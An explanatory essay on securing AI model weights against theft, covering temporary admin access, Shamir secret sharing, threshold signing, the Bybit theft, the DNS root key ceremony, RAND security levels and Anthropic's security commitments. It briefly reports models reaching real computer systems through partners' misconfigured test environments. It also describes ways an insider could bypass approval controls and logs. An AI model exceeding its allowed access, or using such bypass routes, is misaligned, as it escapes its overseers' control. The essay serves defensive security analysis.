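Requiring two people to be present at a server rack prevents a technician from opening a machine alone. A developer can apply similar rules to powerful accounts and keys, so that people have dangerous access only for as long as a job takes and can't use the most dangerous kinds alone.

### One request for administrator rights

Suppose a disk fails in a server that stores model weights, and an engineer needs administrator rights to repair it. At many companies she would already have those rights permanently, as would everyone else on her team. Under strict privileged access management she has no standing rights, so she has to ask:

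1. She requests administrator rights on that one server for two hours and gives the number of the fault report as her reason.
2. The system checks that the fault report exists and that she belongs to the repair team. It then asks a colleague to approve.
3. Once the colleague agrees, the system issues a credential that works only on this server and expires after two hours.
4. She works through a gateway, a separate computer that passes on her commands and records them.
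5. After two hours the system withdraws her rights and closes any connection she has left open.

Suppose 20 engineers have permanent privileged access. A thief who steals one of their logins can use it at any time, and the 20 accounts together hold these rights for 175,200 account-hours a year. If each engineer instead has the rights for two hours a month, the total falls to 480 account-hours, a reduction of more than 99%. Outside those hours, a stolen login usually gives access to nothing important, and a thief who wants more has to submit a request that a colleague might question.

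Granting temporary access to fix a fault does much less against an insider, who can wait for a real fault and use it as an excuse. The time limit still helps if the company also limits outgoing traffic. At 10 megabytes per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take 14 two-hour sessions, and somebody might question the repeated requests for access.

The gateway has to store its recordings where she cannot edit them. An administrator can usually delete the logs on the machine she administers.

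### Emergency access and the person who edits the rules

Companies often keep an emergency account that works without approval, known as break-glass access, for times when the approval system fails or no approver can be reached. They might lock the account's password in a safe, alert several people whenever someone uses the account, and change the password afterwards.

An alarm on the emergency account doesn't block its use, so it may deter an engineer who hopes to keep her job but not one who plans to flee. An attacker can also create the emergency, for instance by crashing the approval system so that staff have to take the account's credentials out of the safe. A sensible company would therefore limit what the account can do. Staff may urgently need to restart a server, but it is hard to think of an emergency that requires them to send model weights outside the company.

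The administrator who maintains the approval system could add himself to the list of approvers, or create an account for an imaginary colleague and use it to approve his own request. He could then restore the original settings and delete the record of the change. The company can require a second person to approve any change to the rules, and can send the logs to a system that other people run. But if the administrator controls the computer that runs the approval software, he may be able to bypass the software.

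### Counting approvals and dividing keys

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve an action. Software normally enforces this rule. The complete key to the weights is stored on a server or in a hardware security module (HSM), and a program counts the approvals before using the key. Anyone who takes over that program can use the key without any approvals.

A threshold scheme is a cryptographic method in which any *m* of *n* holders can together use a secret key, but fewer cannot. Because this limit is mathematical and nobody has the complete key, an administrator cannot change the rule, and an attacker who takes over one holder's computer gets nothing usable.

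Software can require a reason, set a time limit and record who agreed, whereas any *m* holders in a threshold scheme can use the key for whatever they like. The scheme also protects only the key, not the weights once the holders have decrypted them.

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about splitting access, in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

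### How to split the number 7

Shamir's method splits a secret using geometry instead of padlocks. The secret is the height of a straight line at zero, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can recover the secret because two points determine a line, but one holder alone cannot because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Like ECDSA, the scheme works with remainders, and this small example divides by 11. The secret is 7 and the slope, chosen at random, is 3, so the line is

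f(x) = 7 + 3x

The three holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Any two holders can work back to the line's value at zero. Between holders 1 and 2, the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which counts as 3 because −8 + 11 = 3. One step back from 10 is therefore 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from 2 is −4, which counts as 7. Between holders 1 and 3, the line changes by −5, which counts as 6, over two steps. That is 3 per step, so they also get 7.

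A single share gives no clue to the secret. Holder 1 knows only that the line has a height of 10 at point 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so holder 1 has no reason to favor any secret, and more computing power would not help. Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number larger than the key, so that nobody can simply guess the key. When recovering the key must take more than two holders, they use a curve with more coefficients, such as a parabola, which three points determine.

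The company can change the shares without changing the secret. If it picks a new line, 7 + 5x, the three shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and later steals holder 2's new one, 6, will calculate 3 instead of 7. This protects against someone who collects shares over several years, but only if the holders destroy their old ones, because two people who each keep an old share can still recover the secret.

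Shamir also suggests giving important people more shares. Under a rule that requires three shares, a company president who held three could act alone. That might suit signing company cheques, but an attacker who compromised the president would need nobody else.

### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's main example, executives carry cards that each hold one share of the company's signing key. A device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device contains the complete key while it is signing, so somebody who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign later cheques without the executives' cards. Shamir writes that the device doesn't need protection against inspection because it contains no secret, but that is true only when it is idle.

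Threshold signing removes that moment. NIST (2025) describes threshold schemes as ones in which the parties carry out an operation jointly while the key stays divided among them. Schnorr signatures, which are related to the signatures that FIDO tokens make, show how this is possible. The formula is

s = k + c·d

where *d* is the private key, *k* is a random number used once and *c* is a number calculated from the message and some public values. It involves only addition and multiplication by a public number, so two people can each do part of the work.

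Take the secret 7 as the private key, keep working with remainders after dividing by 11, and let c = 4. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7. So holder 1 contributes 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves 9, and holder 2 contributes −2, which also counts as 9. Each adds a random number of their own:

- Holder 1 picks 5 and calculates 5 + 4 × 9 = 41, which leaves 8.
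- Holder 2 picks 9 and calculates 9 + 4 × 9 = 45, which leaves 1.

The two holders publish 8 and 1, which add up to a signature of 9. Someone with the whole key, 7, would get the same answer. The two random numbers add up to 14, which leaves 3 when divided by 11, and 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which leaves 9. Neither holder reveals a share, because the random numbers disguise the shares, and no computer ever contains the whole key.

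Real protocols also have to deal with holders who cheat. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) is a detailed public specification. NIST is still gathering material on threshold methods more generally. It published its final request for submissions, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January and scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October. Developers can use threshold signing now, but with less official guidance than for an ordinary HSM.

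### What a three-of-five rule gains

Suppose five people hold shares of a key, and over a year an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of them, independently of the others. If any three shares are enough to use the key, the attacker succeeds with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Suppose a key is split among five people so that any three can use it together, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each person. The attacker's chance of compromising at least three of them is about 0.12%, roughly 43 times lower than the 5% chance if one person held the whole key.

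This calculation assumes that each holder's risk is independent, but all five might use tokens with the same flaw or depend on the same help desk. If there is also a 1% chance of a single failure that compromises all five, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, and the split key is only four or five times safer than a single holder.

Splitting a key also makes it harder to use. In the last column of the table, each holder is assumed to be unavailable 10% of the time, again independently of the others. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates from real companies.

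| Holders needed, out of five | Attacker succeeds, independent risks only | Attacker succeeds, with a 1% shared failure | Legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

Giving five people a key that any of them can use alone is much riskier than giving it to one. Requiring more than three holders to act together adds little protection here, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failure. Halving the chance of that failure to 0.5% would reduce the total risk with three holders to about 0.6%, while adding more holders could not bring it below 1%.

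### Can a lone insider get past two approvals?

Security teams often say that a two-person rule stops a lone insider. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Every route to the weights requires the approvals.
2. The approvers are independent of each other.
3. The approvers see what they are approving.
4. No one person can change the rule.

If all four conditions hold, an insider needs an honest colleague to knowingly agree to a theft, which is unlikely. But each condition can fail.

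Covering every route to sensitive files is hard because companies make copies of them. A two-person rule on the main store of weights achieves little if one administrator can read the nightly backup, or if an automated job has its own key to the same files. Microsoft's leading theory about its stolen 2016 signing key involves a similar gap, in which the key left its secure system by mistake.

Approvers can lose their independence even when everyone is honest. Two engineers who sit together and approve each other's requests every day will be reluctant to hold up each other's work, and a junior employee may not dare to refuse a manager. Approvers from another team feel less of this pressure, but they understand less about the work and find a false reason harder to spot. A second approver also makes coercion harder, although the gang in the Northern Bank robbery overcame a similar control by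 taking two employees' families hostage.

The fourth condition fails if one administrator can edit the approval settings without anyone else's approval. The third condition, that approvers see what they are approving, was not met in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

### Bybit: three signatures on the wrong request

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a wallet controlled by an Ethereum blockchain program that carried out only requests with three valid signatures. Bybit's signers read and approved requests on a web page belonging to a supplier, Safe.

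The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators from the security company Sygnia traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer. The attackers used it to alter the web page. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the page worked normally until Bybit's signers tried to move money out of this wallet. It then very probably showed them the transfer they expected while sending a different request to the devices that held their signing keys. After each signature, it restored the original details, so the next signer had no reason to be suspicious either.

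The false request replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. This removed the three-signature rule, which was part of the old program, so the attackers could empty the wallet.

The signers' one chance to notice the false request was on their devices, which received it. Some models can display a request's data, including its destination and a code for the type of operation. Rivas and colleagues think that checking these could have prevented the theft. But much of the data was unreadable to a person, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request with the same unusual code the month before. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a harsher view from Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that helped trace the money. Fierman said the signers approved the request blindly, without verifying the full details on the device. The two accounts are compatible,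 but the design seems more to blame than the signers, because people will usually skip a check that requires them to read computer code on a small screen.

All three signers relied on the same page, so if it deceived one of them, it was likely to deceive the others. Had each independently had a 50% chance of noticing a false request, the request would have got past all three only 12.5% of the time. Threshold signing would not have helped, because the deceived signers would have contributed their parts of the signature just as willingly.

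An AI system that inspected Bybit's withdrawals for signs of fraud did not prevent the theft either. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, but a transaction that approvers were tricked into authorizing may look normal.

Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that display requests in readable form, and a separate service that checks each request against fixed policies. They also suggest a simpler wallet program that could make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. Such a program could not have carried out the attackers' request, whoever signed it. An AI developer could likewise build a system with no command for sending weights outside the company. For requests the system does allow, it could show the approver the file and destination on a separate device that doesn't depend on the page where the request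 began.

Bybit's wallet also handled a request to replace its rules like any other request. If replacing them had required five signatures and a week's delay, someone might have noticed the request before it took effect.

It is hard to say how often people approve requests without checking them. Rivas and colleagues consider blind signing "highly likely to occur" and advise companies to plan for it, but this is their professional judgement, based on a single theft. The 2024 experiment in which about 95% of participants approved a disguised login also suggests the problem is common, though participants were confirming their own logins, not reviewing a colleague's request. A company could measure the problem by occasionally submitting false requests and counting how many approvers refuse.

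### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The most carefully documented example of divided control is in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check DNS answers. The signatures form a chain with the root key-signing key at the top. Someone who had a copy of that key and could interfere with internet traffic could forge answers that passed the check.

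IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root of the domain name system, keeps the root's signing key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in California and Virginia. It uses the key in a formal ceremony about four times a year. The HSMs never connect to a network, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by a volunteer who takes part in the ceremonies.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, to activate an HSM. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that manages the keys for everyday signing. Each officer has a smartcard that helps to unlock the HSM and is kept on site in a safe-deposit box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* requires two keys to open a box, one held by the officer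 and one by the ceremony administrator. The administrator may not enter the ceremony room without a witness. The policy publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the protection comes from the metal keys, the locked rooms and the people watching.

The ceremony follows a written script. As IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains, the witness checks that the administrator follows the script, and records any deviations. An outside auditor also attends, and members of the public may ask to attend. The key may sign only one kind of record, and no signature may be valid for more than 21 days.

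IANA encrypts each key backup with another key, then uses a threshold scheme to divide that second key among seven volunteers so that any five can rebuild it. The volunteers must prove once a year that they still have their shares. If IANA loses track of a backup while moving a new key between sites, it must treat the new key as compromised and never use it, even if there is no sign that anyone copied it.

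All this takes a lot of work. In a talk to network operators, Ondřej Filip listed 14 people, six hours and a script of at least 54 pages for a ceremony in May 2022. That is 84 person-hours, not counting travel, and ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says planning starts six months ahead. Equipment also fails. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe would not open the day before a ceremony in February 2020, and that drilling into it took about 20 hours over two days.

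### When the officers could not travel

The next ceremony, in April 2020, fell in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, a three-of-seven rule would fail about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years. But ten years after the first ceremony, the pandemic simultaneously prevented officers around the world from travelling. ICANN sensibly spreads its officers across the world to reduce the risk from robbers and governments, but that made this problem worse.

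IANA considered either asking officers to hand over their keys or drilling open their safe-deposit boxes. It had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. A week before the ceremony, ICANN's board passed a resolution on contingency plans (ICANN, *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*, 2020). Four officers transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them while they took part remotely. The staff signed nine months of material instead of three so that the next ceremony could be held later.

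This was much better than drilling because the officers agreed to it and could watch. But the officers were supposed to be a check on the organisation, and its staff now held enough credentials to activate the key. IANA (2020) acknowledged that its design had always allowed for an emergency without enough officers, but that nobody had properly defined what would trigger one.

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff may drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes while filming themselves if the officers cannot attend and the current signatures would expire before a postponed ceremony. IANA as an organisation can therefore use the key despite the three-of-seven rule. The rule still stops one dishonest employee, who would have to get past the locked rooms, the safes and the witnesses, and it makes secret use by a larger group much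 harder. An AI developer's two-person rules will have the same limit if its senior managers can order staff to override them.

New equipment can also change how independent the officers are. *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the credentials at ICANN's two sites would be identical with the new HSMs. ICANN accepted this because each officer's box key still works at only one site. The separation that the old cards provided now depends on the physical locks.

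Replacing the DNS root key takes even longer than using it. IANA published the current key in January 2025 but did not begin signing with it until 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, states that the change went as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. IANA will not revoke the old key until January 2027.

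An AI developer could not hold a six-hour ceremony every time a server needed to load a model. The DNS avoids this problem by using its root key only to approve a set of everyday keys, which then do the routine signing for three months, as IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* describes. A developer could likewise use its master key only a few times a year, with several people required each time, and let software control the everyday keys. A thief might still steal an everyday key, but the developer could replace it without replacing the master key.

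## What AI developers defend against and what they leave out

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a defence is meant to stop. The DNS root ceremony, for example, is meant to stop one dishonest employee but not IANA as a whole. A threat model also determines what counts as failure. A developer that promises only to stop criminal gangs has still kept its promise if a foreign intelligence service steals its weights.

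### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary AI developers use for these threats comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from guessing passwords to sending soldiers to seize a data centre. Several rely on people, including bribery, extortion and training someone to get hired by the company.

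The team then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These scores determined the security level of each defence. For example, if an attack scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 3 for the next, the defence against it went into Security Level 3 (SL3). Each level includes all the defences in the levels below it.

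| Level | Meant to stop | Insiders | Physical access | Logins and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | A cloud provider's normal protection | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Outside the threat model | Guarded data centres, logged visitors | Hardware tokens for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled staff | An insider programme | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Multi-party authorisation |
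| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A stronger programme, with occasional integrity tests | No personal devices near the weights | Confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Supervision of everyone who enters | No back-up way to recover keys |

A company can give all its staff hardware tokens, reach SL2 and still have no defence against its own employees. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

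SL3 covers insiders and groups them with criminals, but an insider's strength depends on who is helping. The grouping fits a disgruntled engineer acting alone. An engineer with the same access who works for a foreign intelligence service also has its money, tools and advice, so she belongs with the attackers in SL4 or SL5.

The SL5 rule on keys allows no emergency route like IANA's drilling of safe-deposit boxes. This gives attackers no such route to exploit, but a company that loses its keys also loses whatever they encrypt. That could include a trained model, and RAND cites an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train.

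The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to be "roughly" at SL4 has not passed any test.

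In 2024 the experts strongly agreed that confidential computing, which encrypts a model while it runs, was the obvious next step. A year later, the TEE.fail researchers forged its attestations. SL4 doesn't rely on encryption alone, because it also restricts who can get near the machine. A developer that adopts the encryption without those restrictions gets much less protection than the experts intended.

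The 2024 report covers only theft of weights. It leaves out intruders who secretly alter a model or sign malware in the developer's name.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

In July 2026 RAND extended the approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five matching levels of protection.

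Weights are easier to guard than training techniques in one respect, because they are too big to copy quickly, whereas a researcher can explain a technique in conversation. Multi-party authorisation doesn't protect techniques, since a researcher can remember them without anyone's approval. Linwei Ding took chip designs from Google, not weights, so his case fits this second framework better than the first.

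Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their main defence, so each person learns only what their own work requires. If one team knows how a company prepares its training data and another knows how it schedules training, a spy in either team can give away only half the method. But researchers often get ideas from other people's projects, and the two teams may never discover they are working on the same problem.

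The measures become much more burdensome at higher levels. At the third level, a company formally classifies its secrets. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation. Under the framework, each company decides which insights justify this much effort.

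### How close anyone is to SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force has since brought together more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, to write a standard for it. The first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, because a company that leaves them out now cannot add them quickly later.

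Formal standards for even the lower levels are still being developed. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk on SL5 and another on a RAND standard for SL3. That month, NIST also published the first public draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Sella Nevo, the 2024 RAND report's first author, calls for a faster, government-backed effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

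Anthropic has tried one part of SL5, which is working on a network cut off from the outside world. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slowed people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The prototypes did not have matching physical security.

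Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the original plan included physical controls. The company nevertheless judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. This self-assessment is generous, though partly fair because the stage due in September was only an inventory of what the company would need, with estimates of cost and time.

### Promises, company reports and outside checks

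A developer can promise that access to its weights will require two approvals, or later report that it does. It can also hire an outsider to try to get the weights with one approval, and then publish what happened. Security documents often present all three side by side in similar language, though they are very different as evidence.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for protecting its more dangerous models, and the plan is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who wanted access to model weights would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary. The plan also included an insider programme and fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic called the plan non-binding and wrote that many of the measures were already in place, but did not specify which.

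| Measure | Latest published position | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware prompt and second person's approval for weights | Plan from October 2024, with many measures "already in place" | A non-binding plan and a partial company report |
| AI that searches records for worrying behaviour by staff | Due by 1 January 2027 | A public goal |
| Major hardening of internal systems | Due by 1 July 2027 | A public goal |
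| Isolated working environment | Prototype by October 2026 | A company report |
| Rules for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards | In place by 31 August 2026 | A company report |
| Controls that bind the chief executive | Recommended for the whole industry | No commitment |

Outside checks are scarcer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, commits the company to a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the controls work. The closest thing to a public test of the controls is Cathedral's break-in, which reached office systems but not the model weights.

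Companies can report sincerely on their safeguards and still be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, describes how Anthropic had to change an earlier rating for the worse after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters against misuse for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the gap was on platforms used by outside contractors. Although these filters are not access controls, Anthropic had strong reason to check them and still missed the problem for most of a year.

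The same Risk Report gives more detail about outsiders' use of Mythos Preview than Anthropic did in April. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, and that this route stayed open for several weeks, including about two in which it gave access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip. This appears to be the Discord group's access, since the model, month and duration all match.

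Other partners have caused security problems without anyone stealing a credential. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company disclosed in July 2026, in which its models got into real computer systems because a partner had misconfigured a test environment. The rules for partners in the table came after these incidents.

Other developers have published commitments that are hard to compare with these. OpenAI reported in 2024 that access to storage for its sensitive research weights needed approval from more than one person. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels, recommending about SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for ones that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for ones that could automate it. Readers can learn from these levels which attackers the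 company has in mind, but not whether an engineer currently needs a colleague's approval. xAI's 2025 framework aimed to stop theft by a motivated "non-state actor", a category that excludes governments.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Its policy did not clearly require this. Earlier versions had included a commitment to pause if safeguards fell short, but the company rewrote that commitment in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, and also evidence that it did not think its security was good enough yet for the next model.

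### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 models to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees.

The same version, issued that month, narrowed the promise by excluding all "sophisticated insiders" and everyone compromised by a state. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. It defined a sophisticated insider as one who had "persistent access" to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

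Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's change log. ASL-3 addressed the danger of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal weights added little to the risk. But a single insider who posted Claude's weights online, as somebody did with LLaMA's, would create the same danger.

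Critics also pointed out that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves and might want to see how a competitor's model works. Their executives could order staff to open the servers. Anthropic promised to defend against corporate espionage, but the critics doubted that current hardware could keep these companies out. Anthropic has still kept its promise if the executives count as sophisticated insiders, whom the promise doesn't cover, but that means treating executives of rival companies as Anthropic's own insiders.

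One person at Anthropic said the scenario was out of scope because of the May change. Another took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, which put a data-centre technician without that access in scope. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such technicians, but said this was his impression and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. He could not explain why the definition referred to access to systems rather than to weights.

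The best technical argument on Anthropic's side is that being near a server does not by itself let someone read its data. Amazon designed its cloud servers so that no employee can see a customer's data, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. This is good evidence that administrators can't read the data using the system's own commands, but weaker evidence about a provider willing to attach its own equipment to the machine, as in the TEE.fail attack.

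The critics have the better case on the wording, because Anthropic wrote "systems that process model weights" and some data-centre staff plainly have access to those systems. But on that reading the promise doesn't cover these staff, so Anthropic didn't break it. On a narrower reading the promise does cover them, and whether Anthropic broke it depends on how well each provider controls its own staff, which outsiders have too little information to judge. Neither side showed that anyone at a provider had taken weights or tried to.

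Later policies have made the argument partly out of date. Since February 2026, Anthropic has no longer listed controls for future models and instead describes the case that a developer should be able to make. For AI that could automate research, it recommends protection against even top-tier states and against insiders with the highest access. It also suggests that companies bound by a credible shared safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights, an exemption that might one day cover Google and Microsoft. These recommendations are more ambitious than the old policy, but they are meant for the whole industry. Anthropic promises less than it did before, because it does not commit to following them alone.

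Anthropic is also starting to build its own data centres, and in October it added goals for their physical security. Using its own data centres would mean trusting fewer cloud employees, but Anthropic would then have to vet and supervise the technicians itself.

### The case for watching staff, and the case against

Google had the records that exposed Ding for more than a year before anybody examined them. Most companies have the same problem because they log far more than people can read. Anthropic plans to have AI read the records of all its critical development work and look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, which could catch a slow theft like Ding's in days.

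Monitoring employees for theft would also flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, one of whom is stealing, and its monitoring has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each of the others. It will flag about 30 honest people, so each person it flags has only about a 3% chance of being the thief. That is tolerable if the company politely questions the people flagged, but not if it suspends them.

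How much privacy staff lose depends on what the company is protecting. It can protect model weights by monitoring a few systems and ignoring everything else employees do, but to protect ideas it has to pay attention to their conversations, travel and friends. Vetting goes further into private life because it looks for debts, affairs and relatives abroad that a blackmailer could use.

Employees with relatives abroad raise a hard question about fairness. RAND notes that attackers can threaten an employee's family, and a government can do this more easily to people who live under its control. A loyal engineer whose parents live in China may therefore face a risk that her colleagues do not. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and excluding people like her would also work badly as a defense. RAND's examples of damaging spies include two American citizens, Robert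 Hanssen of the FBI, who said he did it for money, and Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America. A recruiter can also pretend to represent a cause the employee believes in, so even a perfect test of loyalty to one country would miss some recruits.

Limiting what any employee can do alone reduces both the risk of coercion and the need to ask about employees' families. If no single engineer can export model weights, a government gains less by threatening one engineer's parents, and the company doesn't have to ask where its engineers' parents live.

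Monitoring can also silence people who want to report wrongdoing. An employee who collects documents to show a regulator looks much like one who collects them for a rival. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but a nervous employee may doubt that any report is anonymous if the company records nearly everything on its systems. An outside channel that the security team cannot see would be easier to trust.

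Secrecy also reduces the number of people who know enough to object. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to show its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with a few redactions. Anthropic's reasons are sound, since the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. But it relies on employees who have seen the full report to speak up if the public version is misleading, and there may now be fewer of them.

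Strict security rules may also drive away recruits. Good researchers can choose between employers, and some will avoid one that searches their bags and makes them get their holidays approved. A company that loses its best security engineers this way could become less secure. The experts who advised RAND disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity and company culture.

The people who run the monitoring become powerful insiders themselves. They know what triggers an alert and may be able to switch it off, and they can read their colleagues' messages. Somebody outside their team has to check their work, and their manager should not be the only one who sees the results.

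### When the insider runs the company

A chief executive can order an administrator to give him access and dismiss one who refuses, so he does not need to steal a credential or deceive an approver. He might want to take the weights to a new venture, or to have staff secretly train a model to favour his interests. If misuse means using access without permission, it is hard to define for someone who grants the permissions, so the limits have to come from the board or the law.

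Anthropic acknowledges this. For AI that could automate research, it recommends controls on employees "up to and including the company’s CEO". It doesn't promise to adopt these controls, or its other industry-wide recommendations, if other developers don't.

Its current rules give the chief executive a lot of authority. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they usually tell the board afterwards. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the company's directors. The policy guarantees that a board member can receive employees' complaints about the officer. It contains no such guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly summary of all reports.

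A company could follow the example of the DNS root and give some shares of its master key to people the chief executive cannot dismiss. It could also send its access logs to an outside body as they are written, so that no insider could delete them. Both measures work best against secret misuse. A chief executive with the board's support can openly replace the whole arrangement, and only a regulator or a court could stop that.

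Independent experts embedded in the company are another possible check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and gives them access similar to an employee's. They might notice a leader bypassing the controls, and their careers would not depend on that leader. But they would also have access to secrets, and a spy could bribe or threaten them, so the company has to protect itself against them too. Letting them only read records, not export weights or change a model, would reduce that risk without making them much less useful as witnesses.
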